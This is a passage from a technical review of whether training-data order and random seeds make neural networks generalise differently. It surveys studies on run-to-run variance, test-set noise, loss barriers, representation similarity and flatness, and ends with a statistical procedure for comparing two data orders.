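The phases also give little reason to prefer one normal run over another. At the four smaller sizes, where no run failed, the time spent in each phase explained between 3% and 75% of the variance in final accuracy. But there were only ten runs per size, each described by effectively four numbers, and with ten runs, four unrelated numbers would explain about 44% of the variance on average.

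The outliers don't show whether training loss can rank the normal runs. The training logs are public, so someone could compare the ten runs at each size. The differences in loss are probably small, because changing only the order in the 300-million-parameter model discussed earlier gave a standard deviation of 0.0072 in the final loss.

It is also unclear whether data order caused the two failures, because each seed also changed the starting weights. Retraining the 410-million-parameter model with each failed run's data order and several new sets of starting weights would test this directly. If most of those runs also had spikes, data order would be the likely cause.

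### Changing only the order or only the starting weights

To separate the two factors, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* compares three 160-million-parameter PolyPythias that differ in data order with three that differ in starting weights. It scores an example by how much training on it reduces the squared distance between the weights and their final values. A step that moves the weights from 10 units away to 9 scores 10² − 9² = 19.

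The kinds of text with the highest and lowest scores changed in much the same way during training in all the runs. The slightly greater variation from order came mainly from one run, which had a somewhat different mix of text among its lowest scores. This is weak evidence that order matters more, because each group had only three runs and the curves were compared by eye. The measure compares each run with its own final weights, so two runs could have the same pattern and still end as quite different models. It does not show which model has the lower loss or higher accuracy.

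Image classifiers take little enough compute to allow much larger experiments. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (also known as *Calibrated Chaos*), Jordan (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the training images, with 4,000 runs on CIFAR-10 per experiment. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights did. Varying only the data order also produced about as much variation as varying all three. But in single-epoch runs, varying only one seed produced 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three.

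If the sources of randomness contributed separately, fixing two of them should have reduced the variance in the long runs too. Jordan's explanation is that training amplifies almost any small difference. After 128 epochs, a network with a single starting weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the unaltered network on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect.

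This would also explain why order alone produced nearly as much variation as order and starting weights together in the BERT experiments and the 300-million-parameter model. It means that one shuffle may score higher than another without being a better order, since a tiny change to the starting weights could have produced a gap of the same size.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set

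Suppose a model would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly, and its test consists of 1,000 questions drawn at random. Its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. About a third of such tests would give a score below 89% or above 91%.

That figure is for one model and a new random test. Researchers usually give every run the same test, which reduces the spread because all the runs answer many of the same questions correctly. If every run answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 200, the average score is still 90%, but the standard deviation between runs is √(200 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.71 points. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1 point, even though all the runs are equally good.

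The calculation assumes that a run's success on one uncertain example is independent of its success on another. Jordan checked this with 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs of 64 epochs each. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate predicted by independence by more than two percentage points.

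Average accuracy across the 60,000 runs was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Independent errors on individual images would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. After removing their contribution, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

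A simpler check led to the same conclusion. Jordan split the test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half. On the other half, those runs scored only 0.02 points above average.

Jordan links the size of this noise to *calibration*. Among the images that 30% to 40% of the networks classify as cats, roughly 30% to 40% are cats. If calibration is exact in a task with two possible answers, and all runs are equally good, the variance of the test score is the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is √(0.1/2,000), again 0.71 points. The formula closely matched the spread in 511 two-answer tasks made from CIFAR-10.

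However, the real differences between runs are this small only after long training. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set, and Jordan estimated that 0.52 would remain with unlimited test images. Language models often make only one pass over their data and are still improving when training stops, so the result for fully trained image classifiers may not apply to them.

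### Larger differences on unfamiliar images

Real differences also appeared when the test images differed systematically from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and estimated how much their accuracy would vary if each were tested on unlimited images of several kinds.

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
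|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a deliberately different set of objects | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

On sketches, a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose true accuracies differ by more than a percentage point. This gap is still far smaller than those in the bracket and BERT experiments, where runs could follow different rules.

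Accuracy on the validation set explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any of the unfamiliar sets. This is partly because the differences in validation accuracy were mostly noise, so a larger validation set might reveal a somewhat stronger relationship. Accuracy on one unfamiliar set was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, but not on ObjectNet. The seeds changed several sources of randomness at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of data order.

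### Networks that learn the same images first

Runs can make independent errors and still agree a great deal, because most test images aren't uncertain. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different starting weights and different random batches. At any point in training, nearly all the networks were right about some images and nearly all were wrong about most of the others. As training went on, the networks began to classify images correctly in a similar order in every run.

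Hacohen and colleagues measured how early networks learn each image by averaging the accuracy on it over networks and epochs, so a higher score means earlier learning. The scores from two separate groups of 13 networks had a correlation of 0.99. Averaging over 13 networks removes much of the variation between individual runs, so two single networks would agree less closely. The correlation was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much weaker design. Networks also learned examples in a similar order when trained on different random parts of a dataset, and in a task with questions about programming.

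The data seem to largely determine what these networks learn early, whatever order the examples come in. Hacohen and colleagues also tried showing new networks the examples in the order that earlier networks had learned them, but this didn't seem to help.

The agreement weakened or vanished on three kinds of constructed data:

- *Striped patches*: the images came from 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and the direction of the stripes.
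- *Overlapping clouds of points*: the networks had to tell which of two similar random distributions a point came from.
- *Random labels*: the images were real, but their labels were arbitrary, so the networks could only memorise them.

With random labels, the networks reached 100% training accuracy while their test accuracy stayed at chance, and each memorised the images in a different sequence. On the striped patches, the networks also learned in different sequences but ended with similar accuracy. Learning the examples in a different sequence therefore doesn't imply worse generalisation. Still, these failures are a reason to be cautious about applying results from photographs to modular addition or brackets, or vice versa.

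### Equal loss and equal ability

Training loss would be enough to compare shuffles if two models with the same loss always had the same abilities. The best evidence for something like this comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested the models at regular intervals on 12 tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics.

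When they plotted accuracy against training loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model that reached the same loss sooner. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.996 on ten of the tasks. It was weaker, at −0.80 and −0.83, on two sets of exam questions, where the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

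A model's loss and accuracy both improve during training, so high correlations between them are expected. The shared curve is a more impressive result. It also held for 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and mostly held for the published results of Meta's LLaMA models.

These experiments varied model size and the amount of text, but not the order of the data. Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenisation and architecture fixed in their own models. Their results make it plausible that two runs with different random shuffles and equal loss would have similar benchmark scores, but the experiments didn't test this.

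PolyPythias comes closer because its seeds change the shuffle. Most runs of the same size had similar accuracy, and the two that failed had visible loss spikes. Both results are consistent with loss tracking ability. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, so "equal ability" can at most mean equal average scores.

Models with almost the same loss can differ in accuracy on other tasks, though the known cases also come from changes other than data order. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used artificial text for which the lowest possible loss could be calculated. Once a model's loss had levelled off near this minimum, further training still raised its accuracy on other tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and adding a training objective designed to harm transfer lowered accuracy without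 raising the loss. These differences were clearest near the minimum, which Liu and colleagues thought would take too much computation to reach on real large-scale text.

Random shuffles change the loss so little that its link to generalisation is hard to test. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points as loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0, or by one point for every 0.01. Two shuffles whose losses differ by 0.007 should then differ by 0.7 points in accuracy. But on the 1,000-question test above, two equally good runs would typically differ by about a point. Even if loss ranked the shuffles perfectly, the benchmark scores would often rank them differently. With 10,000 similar questions, the standard deviation of this difference would fall to about 0.3 points, and averaging over many runs with nearly the same loss would reduce it further.

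Training loss is more likely to fail as a predictor of generalisation when the text is sorted than when it is randomly shuffled. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models can reach the same average with different strengths, such as one being better at code and the other at stories. An order that puts all the code last tends to favour one kind of text, while a random shuffle has little tendency to do so because it spreads each kind fairly evenly over training.

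## Measurements that separate models with similar training loss

Two models with the same average loss can differ in their answers, their weights and their internal activations. They can also differ in how quickly the loss rises when their weights change slightly. Researchers can measure each of these differences, but few have done so for models whose training differed only in the order of the data.

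### Disagreement and inconsistency

*Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same input. In a yes-or-no task where their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Measuring disagreement requires only the models' answers to the same inputs, not labels or access to the weights. It can't show which model is right, and it misses differences that the chosen inputs don't reveal. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs agreed on most ordinary examples, although some relied on word overlap far more than others. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right either, since all 100 runs failed almost every misleading passive sentence.

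Disagreement also affects how well a test can rank two finished models, because only questions that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the gap in their scores. Suppose there are 100 such questions in a test of 1,000, and the better model gets 60 of them right. It leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √100/1,000, or 1 point. If there were only 20 such questions and one model got them all right, the lead would again be 2 points, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of only 0.45 points.

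Earlier studies found that the disagreement between two runs roughly equals their test error if both fit the training set perfectly. The calibration that Jordan measured can explain this. It makes the true label behave like another network's answer, so the networks disagree with each other about as often as with the true label. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) reports near-equality on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Even where the rule holds, both models in a pair share the same disagreement figure, so it can't rank one above the other.

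Johnson and Zhang prefer *inconsistency*, which compares predicted probabilities instead of final answers. For two models that give probabilities p and q to the possible answers, it is the average over inputs of the divergence

Σ p log(p/q),

averaged again over pairs of models trained by the same procedure on the same data. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, they disagree, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If they give it 0.99 and 0.51, they agree, but the divergence is 0.62.

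Johnson and Zhang prove an upper bound on the *generalisation gap*, the test loss minus the training loss, that depends on inconsistency. In their experiments, inconsistency predicted the gap well only when the last few batches had little influence on the final weights. Reducing the learning rate to zero during training or averaging the weights of recent steps meets this condition. At a high constant learning rate, noise in the last batches strongly affects the final weights, which raises inconsistency without a matching rise in the gap.

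They then compared inconsistency with two measures of *sharpness*, the opposite of flatness, on ten combinations of dataset, network and type of training. For each combination, they predicted every model's gap from a straight line fitted to the other models. The errors were 0.09 to 0.27 with inconsistency and 0.21 to 1.00 with sharpness, where an error near 1 is very poor. Inconsistency still did better on eight of the ten combinations when they also used labelled data from outside the training set for the sharpness measures.

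Some of this success may come from the choice of models. Johnson and Zhang used four training objectives, two of which explicitly encouraged consistency and also reduced the gap. A measure could separate the objectives well and still fail to rank runs that share an objective. None of the comparisons isolated data order. To compare two designed orders, one could train several models on each from different starting weights and check whether the order with lower inconsistency has the smaller gap. The finished models should have nearly equal full training loss, because a bad model can also have a small gap, and an untrained network has almost none.

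### Loss barriers and the Butterfly Effect

Two models with equal loss may lie in the same low-loss region or in separate ones. If they have the same architecture, researchers can check by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and calculating the loss along the way. The *loss barrier* is the largest rise above the straight-line average of the two endpoint losses:

max over α of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)],

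where α runs from 0 to 1. If both endpoints have a loss of 0.10 and the loss peaks at 1.30 at the midpoint, the barrier is 1.20.

A high barrier can separate two models that behave identically, because swapping a network's hidden units doesn't change its output. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with 0 and multiplies by a second weight. With weights of 1 and 1 in the first unit and −1 and −1 in the second, the network reproduces its input. Swapping the units leaves the output unchanged, but halfway between the two versions every weight is 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

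Kwok and colleagues used barriers to find out when training runs diverge. They trained two copies of a network with the same starting weights, batch order and image alterations, using software set to give repeatable results. At a chosen step, they slightly changed the weights of one copy, either by imitating an extra training step on a random batch or by adding random noise. Without this change, the copies stayed exactly identical, so any later difference came from the change.

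For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced large barriers when made at the start of training, as did changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, at around step 125 of 25,000. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial size produced any barrier.

Both copies received the same batches in the same order, so this experiment doesn't compare orders. But Kwok and colleagues also gave the copies different random batches from a chosen step onwards, and the barriers were at least as high as after a single change of similar size. For networks like these, two shuffles that differ from the first step should therefore normally lead to separate regions, while shuffles that start with the same batches for long enough may not. How quickly runs become stable depends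 on the task. For BERT, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks generalised about equally well even when they were in separate regions. All had a test accuracy of 88% to 90%, and accuracy was unrelated to the height of the barriers between them. Renumbering the hidden units to match two networks didn't lower the barriers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have lowered the barriers.

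The plain distance between two sets of weights takes less computation but is harder to interpret. Greater distance was associated with higher barriers among the CIFAR-10 networks, but there was little or no relationship among fine-tuned language models. When a larger image classifier was pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the two copies ended about 39 units apart whether the change was 0.001% or 0.1% of the initial size, and the barrier was zero both times.

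### Barriers between models with different rules

Among language models, barriers have separated runs that follow different rules. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along the line between pairs of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. They used a stricter measure, the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the ordinary barrier is 0 because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 between the two low points.

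The models were sorted into two clusters, with low gaps within each and higher gaps between them. The same was done for two more tasks, recognising paraphrases (QQP) and judging grammar (CoLA). The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out examples | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, held-out examples | 0.879 | 0.872 |
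| Paraphrases with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, held-out examples | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

All 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster relied heavily on word overlap. Their held-out accuracy was also lower, but only by half a percentage point. Convexity gaps calculated on the training set were also strongly related to the HANS scores. The training loss along the line between two models' weights can therefore help identify which rule each model learned, without any unseen data.

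Barriers show which models resemble each other, but identifying the better cluster still required HANS. Barriers also don't always correspond to rules. RoBERTa models had barriers of similar size but didn't form clear clusters. The method also takes a lot of compute, about 114 GPU-hours to compare all pairs of 100 models.

Unlike the MNLI runs, the CoLA runs apparently differed only in data order. Of the 48 runs, one was separated from the rest by high barriers, and it had the best score on sentences from other sources. A run picked at random would have the best score about 2% of the time. This suggests that order alone can lead training to a region where models generalise differently, but the evidence depends on one run.

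Juneja and colleagues also tracked the paraphrase models during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes crossed into the larger one, while those near a cluster's centre became more firmly part of it. It may therefore be possible to predict some models' final rules before training ends. These results fit the idea that early batches decide which rule a network learns, but they don't isolate the effect of those batches.

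### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs. For each network, list the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Multiplying each row by every other row, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a second table of how similarly the network encodes each pair of inputs. With K and M for these similarity tables, CKA is

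Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²).

CKA is 1 when the tables match up to an overall scale and 0 when they are unrelated. The networks can have different architectures or numbers of units, and renumbering the units doesn't change the result. Kwok and colleagues used a version of CKA on 1,000 inputs and converted it to an angle, so larger values mean less similar networks.

Two networks can have different representations and still behave identically. Suppose two networks classify four photographs as cat or dog: a cat on a light background, a cat on a dark background, a dog on a light background and a dog on a dark background. The first network has a single unit, with activations of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it encodes only the animal. The second has the same unit plus one that encodes the background, with activations of 3, −3, 3 and −3, which its output layer ignores. Both networks always give the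 same answer, but the CKA between their representations is 1/√82, or about 0.11.

Networks with a CKA of 1 can also give different answers. If one of two copies of the second network has an output layer that uses the background unit instead of the animal unit, their CKA is still 1, but their answers differ for two of the four photographs.

In Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, CKA showed that representations differed more when the change to the weights was larger or came earlier, and when the barriers were higher. Representations also differed somewhat between networks with no barrier between them, so CKA detects differences that barriers don't, but it doesn't show whether those differences affect the networks' answers. Attention patterns in the bracket models were also hard to interpret, because some predicted a rule without helping to carry it out.

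Models that give the same answers now can still differ in how well they learn a new task. Liu and colleagues compared two transformers with a hypothetical lookup table whose internal values are the correct probabilities of the missing word. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to identify grammatical categories in artificial sentences.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
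|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss and the lowest accuracy on both tasks. So a representation can contain useful information that doesn't lower the pretraining loss.

### Flatness and its critics

Liu and colleagues suggested that *flatness* could be used to identify the better of two models with equal pretraining loss. A model is flat if its loss rises little when its weights change slightly. They measured this with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in the direction of each weight, so a smaller trace means a flatter model. On a third task, the ordinarily trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model trained to transfer badly.

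At a minimum of the loss, adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. With σ = 0.01, the loss would rise by about 0.0004 for the first model and 0.001 for the second. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting fine-tuning results from a short trial run, measures this rise directly because estimating the trace of a large language model takes a lot of computation and gives unstable results. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) instead defines sharpness as the curvature in the single steepest direction.

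Liu and colleagues also explain why training might favour flat models. Even a perfect language model can't predict every missing word with certainty, so individual examples still have nonzero gradients when the average loss is at its minimum. SGD therefore keeps moving the weights. They prove that, at small learning rates, this movement gradually leads to flatter minima, assuming that the lowest-loss weights form a smooth, connected set. The proof covers SGD on fresh random examples, although they trained their models with AdamW. Like Smith and colleagues' implicit regulariser, it describes random sampling in general, so it can't be used to rank two shuffles.

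Liu and colleagues never varied the data order, so their results don't establish that flatness would detect differences in transfer caused by order.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes a problem with flatness, following Dinh and colleagues: it can be rescaled arbitrarily without changing a model's outputs. For example, if a model multiplies its input by w and then by v, with a loss of ½(vw − 1)², the loss is 0 whenever vw = 1, and the trace of the Hessian there is v² + w². The trace is 2 when v = w = 1 and 100.01 when w = 10 and v = 0.1, though both versions compute the same function. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) discusses measures designed to avoid this problem.

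*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several measures of sharpness on image and language models and found that they correlated poorly with generalisation. They varied instead with training settings such as the learning rate. Juneja and colleagues also found that sharpness was much worse than cluster membership at predicting which BERT models relied on word overlap.

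*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) compared fine-tuned networks at the same training loss. Flatter solutions tended to have lower test error among runs from one pretrained network, but this relationship did not hold across different pretrained networks and could reverse. Networks with similar test error differed in sharpness by almost a factor of two. Runs that differ only in data order share their starting weights, so they resemble the runs from one pretrained network, but the paper's runs differed in learning rate instead of order.

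In the newest test, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*) fine-tuned language models on four private customer datasets at the company Baseten. Within a single combination of model, dataset and training recipe, lower validation loss correlated with higher judged quality (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88). Among models with similar loss, flatness did not reliably help predict quality.

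Later work supports Liu and colleagues' broader point that loss can miss differences in transfer. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models trained with different weight decay could have similar pretraining loss and still perform differently after further training. In *Nexus* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed the optimiser to favour weights where the gradients from different text sources agree. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had almost the same pretraining loss as the one trained with the ordinary optimiser, but its loss on unfamiliar text was 0.012 lower and its accuracy on school mathematics was up to 15% higher.

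Chen and colleagues attribute better transfer at equal training loss to *closeness*, meaning that the best weights for each text source lie near one another. In their simplest model, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K, where a is the curvature, K is the number of sources and σ² measures how far apart their best weights are. With a = 1 and ten sources, reducing σ² from 1 to 0.2 lowers the expected loss on the new task by 0.08 even if the training loss stays the same. Flatness is therefore only one candidate explanation for the better transfer.

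### A procedure for comparing two orders

Because each measure can mislead, a comparison should mainly rely on direct tests of the finished models:

1. Start both runs from one saved copy of all the weights and change only the order of the examples, or only the sequence of fixed batches. Use separate random seeds for order and for dropout or image alterations.
2. Run one order twice with every seed unchanged. If the results differ, the hardware or software is adding its own randomness.
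3. Evaluate every finished model on the same full training set and the same held-out set, with dropout off.
4. Add inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. If nobody knows the candidates, collect varied unlabelled inputs and look for those on which models trained on one order consistently disagree with models trained on the other. Then test any suspected rule on new inputs.
5. Repeat everything with several sets of starting weights, and decide in advance which scores to compare.

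Repeated training runs matter for determining whether one data order tends to produce better models. They don't help with choosing between two finished models, but more test questions do.

With a standard deviation of s between seeds, the number of runs per order needed to detect a gap of d is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d².

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a gap of 1 point, n is 3.9, or about four runs per order. With so few runs, this normal approximation underestimates the number needed. A t-test, which accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation, has about 65% power with four runs per order and needs six to exceed 80%. Detecting a gap of half a point takes about 16 runs per order.

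Pairing runs that share starting weights reduces these numbers only if the paired runs' scores are correlated. The amplification that Jordan and Kwok and colleagues observed suggests the correlation may be weak, at least for networks trained from scratch.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs often need many more runs. Within Juneja and colleagues' larger MNLI cluster alone, HANS scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so detecting a 5-point gap between two orders would take about 76 runs of each. If the runs split between two rules, the share that follows each rule is more informative than the average score. Detecting that one order leads to the better rule in 75% of runs and the other in 50% would take about 58 runs per order.
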